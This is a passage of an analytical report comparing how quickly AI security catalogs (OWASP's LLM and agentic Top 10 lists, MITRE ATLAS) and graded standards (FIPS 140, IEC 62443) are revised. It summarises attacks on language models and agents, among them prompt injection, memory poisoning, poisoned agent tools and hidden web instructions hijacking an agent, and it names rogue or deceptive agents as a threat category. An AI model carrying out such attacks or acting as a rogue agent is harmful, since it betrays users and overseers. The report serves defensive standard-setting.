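At least five other entries changed in scope under their old names:

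- Prompt Injection now has wider coverage of instructions hidden in images or audio, and of injected text that stays in an agent's memory.
- Supply Chain now includes model files that are not what their publisher says they are.
- Data and Model Poisoning now includes attacks that use fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, to remove its safety behavior.
- Unbounded Consumption now concentrates on attackers who can cause expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves.
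- Improper Output Handling now includes insecure code written by AI assistants.

Respan reports that OWASP put new attacks into existing entries because small new categories would have fragmented the list. The titles are stable partly because of this editorial decision.

OWASP made larger changes to the titles in the 2025 edition. It added System Prompt Leakage after real exploits showed that developers could not rely on system prompts staying secret. It also added Vector and Embedding Weaknesses in response to requests for guidance on retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that such applications use to find text with similar meaning.

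OWASP removed two 2023 categories in that edition, splitting Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain and merging Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption. It renamed three others and changed their scope: Model Denial of Service became Unbounded Consumption, Overreliance became Misinformation, and Training Data Poisoning became Data and Model Poisoning. OWASP also expanded Excessive Agency to reflect the growing use of agents.

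The next table gives turnover as a share of all distinct categories in the two editions compared. It counts a merged or split category as dropped, even if another entry took over its content. Changes in wording alone, such as "Insecure" to "Improper" Output Handling, do not count as turnover.

| Measure | 2023 to 2025 edition | 2025 to 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct categories in the two editions | 12 | 10 |
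| New or dropped | 4 (33%) | 0 (0%) |
| New, dropped, or renamed with a change in scope | 7 (58%) | 1 (10%) |
| New, dropped, or changed in scope under any name | At least 8 (67%) | At least 6 (60%) |
| Average rank change of surviving categories | 2.25 places | 1.8 places |

If merged and split categories counted as surviving, the only turnover in titles between 2023 and 2025 would be the two additions, or 20% of the 2025 list. By every measure, the list changed less between 2025 and 2026 than between 2023 and 2025, although the later interval was longer. Meiri (2026), writing from the perspective of the security company Akamai in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, similarly called the new edition "more evolution than revolution".

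Reordering the list can still cause trouble for its users. OWASP numbers entries by rank, so LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Eight of the ten numbers changed meaning between those editions, though no category entered or left the list. Only LLM01 has meant the same risk in all three editions. A contract or test report that cites "LLM06" without a year is ambiguous, and a company that updates its documents has to renumber its citations even where its defenses need no change.

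The 2026 edition's own references to outside documents are more precise. Its single appendix maps the ten risks to nine external frameworks and gives the version of each. A graded standard could cite OWASP's list the same way, by edition and title. The reference would not change without warning, but someone would have to review it whenever a new edition came out.

### What happened to model theft

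Model Theft, the problem that RAND's weight-security levels address, was tenth on OWASP's first LLM list in 2023. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM*, the slides for version 1.0, defines it as accessing proprietary models without authorization, or copying or exfiltrating them. The full entry, OWASP's *LLM10*, covers both physical theft and the extraction of weights to create a functional equivalent.

OWASP removed the model theft category in November 2024 and did not mention the removal in its announcement of the new edition. Part of the category's content moved to Unbounded Consumption, which treats the copying of a model's behavior as one result of letting users run it without limits. That covers distillation, which takes a great many queries. Limiting queries would not stop an intruder from copying the weights from a server, because that requires no queries. The 2026 entry on Unbounded Consumption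 still includes model cloning, but the LLM list has no separate category for ordinary theft of weights.

The Supply Chain entry in the 2026 list deals with compromised weights rather than stolen ones. SC Media reports that it covers third-party models, adapters (small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves) and other model files that attackers might poison, tamper with or replace. For example, a company might download a model with a hidden backdoor. Digital signatures and file hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) let the company check that nobody has altered the file since its publisher released it, but they don't stop a thief from copying it.

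OWASP's choice makes sense for its readers because many companies that build LLM applications rent access to a model and never hold weights that could be stolen. The removal is therefore weak evidence about how likely weight theft is.

OWASP's revisions show the risk of relying on a catalog written for a different purpose. A RAND table of security controls for model weights lists "LLM10: Model Theft" among the threats that encryption and restricted access mitigate. But LLM10 is Unbounded Consumption in the 2025 edition and Improper Output Handling in the 2026 edition. The controls are as useful as before, but the reference no longer leads readers to that threat. If a weight-security level had used OWASP's list to define theft, its definition would have needed revision in November 2024.

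### The agentic series

OWASP's work on agents comes from its Agentic Security Initiative, whose first major document, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, described 15 threats in February 2025. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed ten months later, on December 9, 2025 (OWASP, 2025). According to OWASP's announcement, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, and a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it (OWASP, 2025).

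The table matches each December entry with the closest threats from February. The matches depend partly on judgment. The last column gives the incidents that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario cite as examples when they introduce the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

| December 2025 entry | Closest February 2025 threats | Example incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | EchoLeak |
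| Tool Misuse | Tool Misuse | Amazon Q |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Privilege Compromise; Identity Spoofing and Impersonation | – |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | None | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected Code Execution | Unexpected Remote Code Execution and Code Attacks | AutoGPT |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory Poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agent Communication Poisoning | – |
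| Cascading Failures | Cascading Hallucination Attacks | – |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Human Manipulation; Overwhelming Human in the Loop | – |
| Rogue Agents | Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems; Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors | Replit |

Nine of the ten entries have a clear predecessor. The exception is the supply chain entry, which covers tools and other components that an agent connects to while running. An attacker who tampers with one of them can affect every agent that uses it. This entry was new to the agentic series, but the LLM list had included supply chain risks since 2023.

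Three threats in the February document have no close counterpart in the December list: Resource Overload, Repudiation and Untraceability (the difficulty of proving afterward what an agent did), and Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems. Resource Overload overlaps with Unbounded Consumption on the LLM list. OWASP updated the February document to version 1.1 in December to match the new list, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues called the update minor. Most of the work between February and December evidently went into selecting, combining and explaining threats that the group had already described.

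Sotiropoulos and colleagues stress that the ten risks are "not theoretical", but their introduction names incidents for only six. The other four include Cascading Failures and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, which matter most where several agents work together. These risks may be real but rare, or nobody may have traced an incident to them yet. Either way, they are based more on expert foresight than the other six are.

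The agentic list also overlaps with the older LLM list. Agent Goal Hijack is largely prompt injection with more serious consequences, and Tool Misuse is close to Excessive Agency. OWASP intends the LLM list for models that serve as a component of an application, and the agentic list for models that act through tools and keep memories between sessions. Many products fit both descriptions, so OWASP advises reading the lists together. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents have the weakest counterparts on the LLM list. They concern groups of agents, or agents that act against their users' intentions without any outside attacker.

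### The Agent Control Standard and other recent documents

In 2026 OWASP moved further from describing risks toward telling developers what to do about them. In June it released a maturity framework to help organizations govern the agents they deploy, Infosecurity Magazine reported. On September 2, OWASP announced that the project had been given the Agent Control Standard. The standard is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to "practical runtime enforcement", meaning controls that operate while an agent is running and might, for example, check each action against a policy before the agent carries it out. OWASP's *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* justifies the standard by saying that companies cannot rely on "black-box agents".

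The Agent Control Standard could become more useful than a Top 10 for writing requirements, because an assessor can test whether a system blocks a forbidden action. The announcement describes no ascending levels of protection. The standard is also too new to have a revision history at OWASP, so there is little evidence from it so far about how quickly a testable standard for agents has to change. AISVS, another OWASP project, provides better evidence of that.

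*Securing Agentic Applications V2* followed on November 10, 2026. This guide for builders and defenders covers system design, identity and access, runtime protection, supply chains and testing, for single agents and groups of agents. As of December 2, OWASP's most recent publication was the third part of its *GenAI Data Security Best Practices v2*, dated November 24, and the agentic Top 10 was still in its first edition.

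### How much of this is new?

OWASP published five documents in the four weeks from October 27 to November 24, 2026, but none was a new Top 10. All five were second versions of existing guides, or parts of them, and three were parts of the same data security guide.

New categories have mostly followed new ways of building applications. The 2025 LLM edition added an entry on embeddings after developers had widely adopted retrieval, and the agentic series began as companies gave models tools and memory. These changes in what attackers could reach came every year or two, much less often than new documents but still frequently compared with an eight-year revision cycle.

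There is even less sign of novelty in the software flaws. Shifat and colleagues found 99 types of weakness in their 295 advisories, but no new type specific to LLM systems. The most common was code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run code of the attacker's choosing, with 24 cases. Command injection and the unsafe loading of untrusted data had 22 each. All three are familiar from ordinary software. The researchers took their types from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalog of software flaws that was not designed to record whether a model's behavior helped an attack succeed. An injected prompt that leads to a forbidden command would appear there as command injection. The result therefore shows that old coding mistakes remain common in AI software, but it cannot rule out new ways of exploiting them.

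OWASP's recommended defenses have also become less dependent on particular attacks. The 2026 edition advises developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to design the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone does fool it. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, summarizes Wilson's advice for doing this:

- Give an agent read-only tools instead of general connectors.
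- Keep its requests within the user's own permissions.
- Check its actions against a policy before they reach other systems.
- Require human approval for anything hard to reverse.

None of these depends on how an attacker words or hides a malicious instruction.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, doubts that such controls will be enough. He told ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behavior afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behavior in advance. He would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. His objection is serious for any standard that tries to certify what an agent will do, but weaker for limits on what an agent can access, because an assessor can check an agent's permissions without predicting its behavior.

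The history of Excessive Agency suggests that such limits can last. Its rank rose from eighth to sixth to third, and the tools available to agents changed enormously. But the 2023 slides and the 2026 edition both attribute the risk to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. A requirement written in 2023 to limit those three things would have needed only new examples by 2026.

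## MITRE ATLAS and its monthly releases

OWASP's editors can cover a new attack by widening an existing category without changing its title. MITRE ATLAS has narrower entries, so a new attack more often gets its own, which makes changes easier to count. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, launched ATLAS in June 2021 with 47 entries for attack methods. By May 2026 the catalog had 170.

### How ATLAS is organized

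ATLAS has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* is a guide to its parts for security analysts:

- A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data. ATLAS has 16 tactics. Fourteen come from ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI: gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.
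- A technique is a way of achieving a goal.
- A sub-technique is a variant of a technique. Prompt injection, for example, has direct, indirect and triggered variants.
- A mitigation is a defense against one or more techniques.
- A case study breaks an attack or demonstration down into the techniques used.

In one case from 2020, Microsoft's testers queried an internal model until they could build a working copy of it. They looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, then used those inputs to make the real model approve computing resources it should have refused. The case study lists each step separately, so defenders elsewhere can check which steps they would notice.

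A typical ATLAS technique is much narrower than an OWASP category. *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (AML.T0104) covers attackers who create a harmful tool for agents and publish it where developers look for such tools. On OWASP's language-model list, that would be a small part of the supply chain category. Unlike OWASP's numbers, ATLAS numbers don't depend on rank, so MITRE can add an entry without renumbering the others. A contract that cites AML.T0104 should still refer to the same behavior a year later.

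ATLAS covers both weight theft and attacks on agents. Its techniques include exfiltration through a model's API and exfiltration by ordinary hacking. A single catalog can therefore describe both problems, but ATLAS has no security levels, so MITRE doesn't have to decide how much protection against one is equivalent to protection against the other.

### From irregular to monthly releases

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) page lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025. The average gap was about three months, but gaps ranged from one month to seven, and the longest was from March to October 2024. Some updates added no techniques. The October 2021 release, for example, had two more case studies than the first release but the same 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques, according to MITRE (2021).

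Cunningham and Dotter announced the move to monthly releases in May 2026. MITRE had already come close to that pace over the winter. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, dates version 5.1.0 to November 2025 and version 5.4.0 to February 2026. MITRE has since replaced version numbers with dates, so the release of May 27, 2026, is named 2026.05. If a contract cites a release by its dated name, readers can tell how old that release is, but not how much ATLAS has changed since.

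Assuming no adoption lag, the general formula for the average age of the text gives about 2.1 months with the actual gaps between updates up to October 2025, and half a month with monthly releases. That reduction of about a month and a half is small for a company that takes a year to adopt a new edition. The main benefit of the monthly schedule is that an important addition no longer risks waiting seven months for the next release.

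### How much the catalog has grown

The table's counts for 2021 and September 2025 come from MITRE's release notes, including MITRE (2021) for the launch. The November 2025 counts come from Vectra AI, which took them from MITRE's changelog. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived summary of MITRE's data file, confirms the count of 101 techniques for May 2026. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organization, gives a total of 170 techniques and sub-techniques, which implies 69 sub-techniques.

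| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 101 | 69 | 35 | 57 |

The combined number of techniques and sub-techniques rose 52% in eight months, from 112 in September 2025 to 170 in May 2026. That is a net gain of about seven entries a month, compared with little more than one a month over the previous four years. Nearly half of the increase had occurred by November 2025, well before MITRE announced the monthly schedule.

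New entries made up at least 34% of the May 2026 catalog, which had grown by 58 entries since September 2025 to reach 170. Turnover was higher if MITRE also withdrew or redefined entries, because net counts can hide those changes. For example, ATLAS had 16 tactics in June 2021 and again in November 2025, when MITRE added Command and Control. It had only 15 in September 2025, so MITRE must have dropped or merged at least one tactic after June 2021.

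The notes for version 5.0.0 list seven new techniques and eight new sub-techniques, which together made up 13% of the catalog. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" because developers were by then giving models many kinds of tools besides plugins. Counting the old and new names as two attacks would exaggerate the turnover. Vectra AI's guide still used the old name in places after the February 2026 release, so even people who write about ATLAS can be months behind it.

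### The additions for agents

Fourteen of the 15 new entries in version 5.0.0 came from MITRE's work with Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. They include planting instructions in an agent's memory to affect later conversations, and changing a configuration file that several agents share. Others cover finding passwords in an agent's settings, working out which tools and data an agent can reach, and making an agent send data out through a legitimate tool such as email.

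Most of these techniques have close equivalents in ordinary hacking. Intruders have long looked for stored passwords, changed settings to keep their access and disguised stolen data as normal traffic. Attackers can now often do these things by instructing the agent. A rule that forbids storing passwords in readable configuration files would cover one of the new techniques without mentioning agents.

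Zenity had already described many of the attacks in its AI Agents Attack Matrix, which the partners adapted for ATLAS. MITRE adopted the entries in September 2025, but attackers or researchers may have known about the attacks much earlier. A catalog can also grow quickly because more people are working through a backlog, even if attackers are inventing nothing unusual that year. Cunningham and Dotter say a project with 16 contributing companies helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

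### Could maturity labels filter threats for a standard?

Version 5.0.0 also introduced a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique:

- "Feasible" techniques have worked in academic or other research.
- "Demonstrated" techniques have worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- "Realized" techniques have appeared in a real attack by a threat actor.

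A slower standard could use the labels to choose which threats to cover. It might require developers to address every technique labeled "realized" in each January's ATLAS release, with three months to comply. MITRE could then add speculative techniques each month without changing anyone's obligations. The list in force would be nine months old on average by the estimate L + T/2, which is slow for a catalog but fast for a graded standard.

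The labels are a rough guide, however, because one real attack is enough for "realized", whether it did great harm or almost none. And a rule that covers an attack only after it has been used protects nobody from its first use. That may be acceptable at SL2, where the attackers are opportunists who mostly reuse known methods. It would be a poor rule for SL5, where the attackers are intelligence agencies whose successes may stay secret for years. RAND's own test for including an attack did not always require evidence of real-world use. A graded standard could similarly require "realized" at its lower levels and accept "demonstrated" or "feasible" at the higher ones.

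### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across a user's computer and accounts without continuous human oversight. In early 2026 security researchers reported a series of problems with it, and MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four of them on February 9. This was the first ATLAS rapid-response report, a format that lets MITRE publish between regular releases.

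| Date of incident | What researchers showed | Days to MITRE's report |
|---|---|---|
| January 25 | Hundreds of control interfaces were open to the internet and exposed users' credentials | 15 |
| January 26 | A harmful add-on in a public registry could run code on users' computers | 14 |
| February 1 | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer | 8 |
| February 3 | Hidden instructions on a web page could give an attacker lasting control of the agent | 6 |

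The average delay was about 11 days, and each incident had a numbered ATLAS case study by the time the report came out. ATLAS added the more general lessons almost as quickly, a pace few graded standards could match. Vectra AI lists "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" among the techniques added in February, and the technique's definition gives OpenClaw's registry as one of several places where attackers might publish such tools.

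MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but it found that all the techniques involved had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. The seven were probably newer to ATLAS than to attackers. One addition that month was Escape to Host, in which a program breaks out of an isolated environment into the machine running it. This is a familiar problem in ordinary computing. At least five other techniques in the report had been in ATLAS since September, including changes to an agent's configuration and theft of data through its tools. The four incidents came from researchers, so they are better evidence of what attackers could do than of what attackers were doing.

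The investigation was less complete on defense. MITRE listed mitigations as still under investigation for malicious links, changes to an agent's configuration, and escape to the host. A catalog can usefully publish a threat before anyone has settled on a defense. But a standard needs a control that an assessor can check, so even a frequently revised standard would have had to wait to cover these three techniques.

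For the other techniques, the report relies on ten mitigations, several of which recur. They include limiting an agent's permissions, restricting its use of tools when it handles untrusted data, and requiring human approval for its actions. MITRE also mapped the attacks as a graph to look for techniques that attackers rely on repeatedly, which *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls "chokepoint techniques". The common ones were prompt injection, the misuse of an agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. A control at one of these points could stop several attacks, including some nobody has thought of yet, and would need revising less often than separate rules for each attack.

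### ATT&CK has been changing twice a year

Some catalogs outside AI are also revised quickly. MITRE's *Version History* shows that ATT&CK came out at irregular intervals in its first years. Since October 2020, MITRE has released major versions twice a year, in April and October, up to version 20 on October 13, 2026. It also publishes minor versions, mostly to correct typos and data.

The next table compares recent growth in ATLAS with growth in ATT&CK's Enterprise section, which covers company networks. The ATT&CK figures for version 18 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and those for version 20 come from MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

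| Catalog and period | Techniques and sub-techniques | Net growth | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, September 2025 to May 2026 | 112 to 170 | 52% | 26 to 35 |
| ATT&CK Enterprise, October 2025 to October 2026 | 691 to 706 | 2% | 44 to 44 |

ATT&CK's coverage is much more mature and already includes most of what an intruder does on a company network. ATLAS may slow down too as it works through its backlog, unless developers keep building new kinds of systems that attackers can exploit. The two catalogs also overlap, since version 20 of ATT&CK added AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

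MITRE revises ATT&CK substantially even when net growth is low. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April describes the split of a long-standing tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. MITRE also replaced nine techniques for industrial control systems with sub-techniques of broader entries. For instance, "Default Credentials" became a variant of "Insecure Credentials". An earlier reorganization had a much larger effect on the counts. MITRE's *Updates* (2020) reports that the number of Enterprise techniques fell from 266 to 156 when MITRE introduced 272 sub-techniques, a drop caused by the new structure rather than by a decline in attack methods.

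MITRE has rules for such changes that a standard citing the catalog could use. It "revokes" an entry when another replaces it, so a standard could automatically follow the reference to the replacement. It "deprecates" an entry when it drops it without a replacement, and someone would then have to decide whether the related requirement still made sense. MITRE can also restore an entry, as it did in October 2026 with a technique for attacking mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, a version superseded four years earlier.

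The mitigation counts matter most for a graded standard, because a standard consists mainly of defenses. ATT&CK's Enterprise section gained 15 techniques and sub-techniques in a year with no net change in its 44 mitigations. ATLAS gained 58 techniques and sub-techniques but only nine mitigations. Some of this stability comes from broad wording, since a mitigation called "Generative AI Guardrails" can keep its name while the software behind it changes completely. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a standard built around defenses could change far more slowly than the catalog of attacks it addresses.

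Industrial control systems already have both an attack catalog and graded security standards. MITRE revises the catalog twice a year, while the IEC 62443 standards, used by factories and utilities, have a separate and much slower schedule.

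## FIPS 140 and IEC 62443: graded standards with long revision intervals

Two older graded standards show which parts of such documents change slowly and why. FIPS 140, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, was revised in 2019, almost 18 years after its previous edition in 2001. The system requirements in IEC 62443, the industrial control standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), date from 2013, and IEC had not issued a second edition by mid-2025. FIPS 140 has the fuller record because NIST publishes the progress of individual products through validation, so adoption lag can be measured as well as the revision interval.

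### The four levels of FIPS 140

The levels differ most visibly in how a module withstands someone who can touch it and in how its users have to identify themselves.

| Level | Physical protection | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, or none for pure software | No authentication needed |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that reveal tampering | Authenticate by role, such as "operator" |
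| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens it | Authenticate as individuals |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Authenticate as individuals with more than one factor |

Laboratories assess a module in 11 areas, and its overall level is the lowest it reaches in any area that applies. A maker can still advertise a higher level in a single area. For example, NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows an Apple key store as "SL2/PHY3", which evidently means Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security.

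FIPS 140 levels grade only the cryptographic module. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that a certificate does not cover the application that calls the module or the access control around it. A bank could put a Level 3 module behind a badly written application and the certificate would still be valid. FIPS 140 is therefore a precedent for grading one component and leaving the surrounding applications to other standards.

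NIST's first edition, FIPS 140-1, defined four security levels in 1994. FIPS 140-3 has the same four, according to Secure Controls Framework's *What is FIPS 140-3 and how does it replace FIPS 140-2?*, but adds testing for non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret key from outside the module, for example by measuring a chip's power consumption. Paul Kocher and colleagues published the best-known method, differential power analysis, in 1999, 20 years before FIPS 140-3. A similar delay would be far too long for rules on agents.

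### From FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

The dates from 2019 onward come from NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* and *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. NIST runs the program (CMVP) with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2001 | Publication of FIPS 140-2 |
| March 22, 2019 | Approval of FIPS 140-3 |
| March 20, 2020 | Publication of its supporting documents, the SP 800-140 series |
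| September 22, 2020 | First submissions for validation under FIPS 140-3 |
| September 22, 2021 | End of submissions for new FIPS 140-2 certificates |
| September 21, 2026 | Last day for using FIPS 140-2 modules in new federal systems |

Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, reported that the old certificates moved to "Historical" status on September 21, as scheduled. Federal agencies may keep a Historical module in an existing system but may not use it in a new one.

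Some buyers needed an exception even after seven years' notice. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) describes manufacturers that had designed voting systems around an active module that lost its active status before the systems finished certification. The Commission agreed to consider such systems case by case if manufacturers submitted them before January 1, 2027. Systems submitted on or after that date must contain an active module.

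FIPS 140-2 was more than 25 years old when it stopped being acceptable for new systems. Its successor's adoption lag depends on what counts as adoption. The government opened submissions for FIPS 140-3 18 months after approving it, closed new submissions under the old edition after 30 months, and retired the old certificates after 7.5 years. With a revision interval (T) of 17.8 years and an adoption lag (L) of 1.5 to 7.5 years, the estimate L + T/2 gives an average age of 10.4 to 16.4 years for the text in use. This estimate assumes that every edition follows the same pattern, which is doubtful because FIPS 140-1 lasted only about seven years.

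NIST based FIPS 140-3 on ISO/IEC 19790:2012, an international standard that was already seven years old when FIPS 140-3 appeared. ISO and IEC published a newer edition of 19790 in 2025, but FIPS 140-3 refers to the 2012 edition.

### How long products wait for a certificate

An accredited laboratory tests each module, then the CMVP reviews the laboratory's report. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows how long this can take. Version 3.5 came out in April 2025. By October 9, the laboratory had finished testing and only the CMVP's review remained (OpenSSL, 2025). The certificate arrived in November 2026, about 19 months after the release (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Preparation and laboratory testing therefore took about six months, and review took about 13. The split is approximate because OpenSSL submitted version 3.5.4 and the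 certificate covers 3.5.9.

A module can spend much of its time in the FIPS 140 queue waiting for review to begin. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that an Intel networking module had spent at least 341 days in the queue by May 2026. It waited 250 days for review, which took 50 days, and the laboratory took another 40 to respond to comments.

By late 2026 the wait for a reviewer had probably shortened. On November 30, NIST's queue listed 181 modules, with details for 172. Only 13 of those 172 were waiting for review to begin, and nine of the 13 had reached that stage within the previous five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there since 2025. Laboratories must pay a fee before review starts, so the reviewers may not have caused those four delays. About 50 modules were waiting for a laboratory to respond to comments.

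In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US program that authorizes cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules in review, 234 in laboratories and 614 with certificates. If the count of 285 and NIST's November figure measure the same queue, it shrank by more than a third in about four months.

FedRAMP gives a cloud company three options while its new module is awaiting certification. The company can switch to a different module that already has a certificate, stay with a retired one, or install the new one early. It should track either of the last two as an open vulnerability. Slow certification can therefore leave a company choosing between older code whose certification has expired and newer code that is still uncertified.

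### Fixed levels and changing lists

FIPS 140-3 keeps the details that become outdated fastest separate from its security levels. The general requirements come from ISO/IEC 19790 and the tests from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759. NIST can change specified parts of both through the SP 800-140 series. SP 800-140C lists the approved algorithms for encryption, signatures and similar functions. According to NIST's *CMVP-Approved Security Functions* (2023), this list replaces the one in Annex C of ISO/IEC 19790. SP 800-140D lists approved ways to generate and exchange keys.

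NIST published SP 800-140C as an ordinary document in March 2020 and revised it in May 2022. It revised the document again in July 2023 (Calis, 2023, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)-Approved Security Functions*), when it moved the lists in SP 800-140C and SP 800-140D to web pages so that it could update them "more quickly" (NIST, *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods*). The change logs in NIST's *SP 800-140C* and *SP 800-140D* show updates on seven later dates up to June 2026, or about one every five months. MITRE ATLAS, a threat catalog, averaged one update every three months before it switched to monthly updates, so NIST has not updated these lists much less often than that.

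NIST added two algorithms to its approved lists on August 13, 2024, a day before the notice in the Federal Register (2024), without changing any of the four security levels. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break the methods now in general use. A Level 3 module still needed the same enclosure and the same kind of authentication, but its maker could now submit ML-KEM as an approved function. In the public register of certificates, the entry for a library used by the Go programming language in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) gives the overall level and the approved algorithms in separate fields.

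Products took much longer to change than the lists. OpenSSL took eight months after the update to release software with both algorithms and another 19 months to get its certificate, 27 months in all. Companies that sell products built on OpenSSL then have to package and test the validated version before their customers can use it. Hurst found that by December 2026, only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records (less than 3%) covered either algorithm.

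The one-day update also followed a long evaluation. NIST called for candidate algorithms in December 2016, and cryptographers spent years trying to break them. Safeguards for agents would also need evidence that they work before they could be listed.

Withdrawing an algorithm can affect certificates more abruptly. After December 31, 2023, NIST stopped accepting modules that used Triple-DES, an older cipher, for approved encryption. It scheduled FIPS 140-3 modules that still did so to become Historical on January 1, 2024. Modules may still use Triple-DES to decrypt old data. Even online lists can lag behind policy. NIST added a note about this change to its web lists only in December 2024, 11 months after the rule took effect.

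A module could therefore lose its active status even though neither it nor the definition of its level had changed. Buyers have to check a module's status and algorithms as well as its level.

NIST has given more notice of a larger withdrawal. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, set out the move away from algorithms that quantum computers could break. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that after 2030 the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet connections. The change will affect many products but does not require a new definition of Level 2 or Level 3.

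### The security levels of IEC 62443

IEC 62443 defines its levels by the attacker's means and skill, as RAND does. Part 3-3, published in August 2013, sets requirements for a whole control system, such as the one that runs a chemical plant.

| Level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| SL2 | Deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
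| SL3 | Sophisticated attacks, with moderate resources and motivation and skills specific to control systems |
| SL4 | Sophisticated attacks, with extensive resources, skills specific to control systems and high motivation |

RAND gives figures for its attackers' staff and budgets, while IEC uses words such as "moderate". IEC's vaguer definitions go out of date more slowly because they contain no figures, but assessors can more easily disagree about them.

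Part 3-3 turns the levels into requirements that an assessor can check. SL1 requires the system to identify and authenticate all human users. SL2 adds a unique identity for each person, so a shared password is no longer enough. SL3 adds multifactor authentication for access from untrusted networks, and SL4 extends it to all networks. None of these requirements refers to a product or a particular way of stealing passwords, which helps explain why they remained usable for more than a decade.

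Under IEC 62443, a plant's operator divides the plant into zones and sets a target level for each, so equipment that prevents explosions can have a higher target than a reporting system. The standard also distinguishes the level a product is capable of from the level an installed system achieves. A component capable of SL3 may end up in an SL1 installation if the operator configures it badly. Similarly, an AI agent could achieve a lower level than it is capable of if its user grants it too many permissions.

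Other parts of IEC 62443 have also gone many years between editions. IEC published part 2-1, on security programs for plant operators, in 2010 and its second edition in 2024. The first edition of part 2-4, on service providers, came out in 2015 and the second in 2023. IEC can add parts without reissuing the others, and in 2023 it published part 1-5, a scheme for writing profiles that select requirements for a particular industry or use.

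### How ISO and IEC revise a standard

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, develops standards in much the same way as IEC. Their joint directives set out the main stages:

1. National members vote on a proposal, usually over 12 weeks.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. Members comment on a committee draft for 8 to 16 weeks. The committee may repeat this stage if they disagree.
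4. Members vote on an enquiry draft over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. Members vote on the final draft, over eight weeks in ISO and six in IEC. The committee can skip this vote if the draft needs no technical changes.
6. ISO or IEC publishes the standard.

ISO usually schedules 18 to 36 months for a project. These votes and comment periods take at least about 40 weeks of that, and drafting and responding to comments take most of the rest.

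Because the work takes three years, much of an interval of 12 years or more must pass before the work starts. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, and its members can decide to confirm, revise or withdraw it. If a three-year revision starts at the first five-year review, the interval is eight years. If it starts at the second, the interval is 13 years, the same as the gap between the 2012 and 2025 editions of ISO/IEC 19790. IEC sets a "stability date" for each publication and leaves the text unchanged until then unless it finds a reason to act sooner.

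### What slow revision buys

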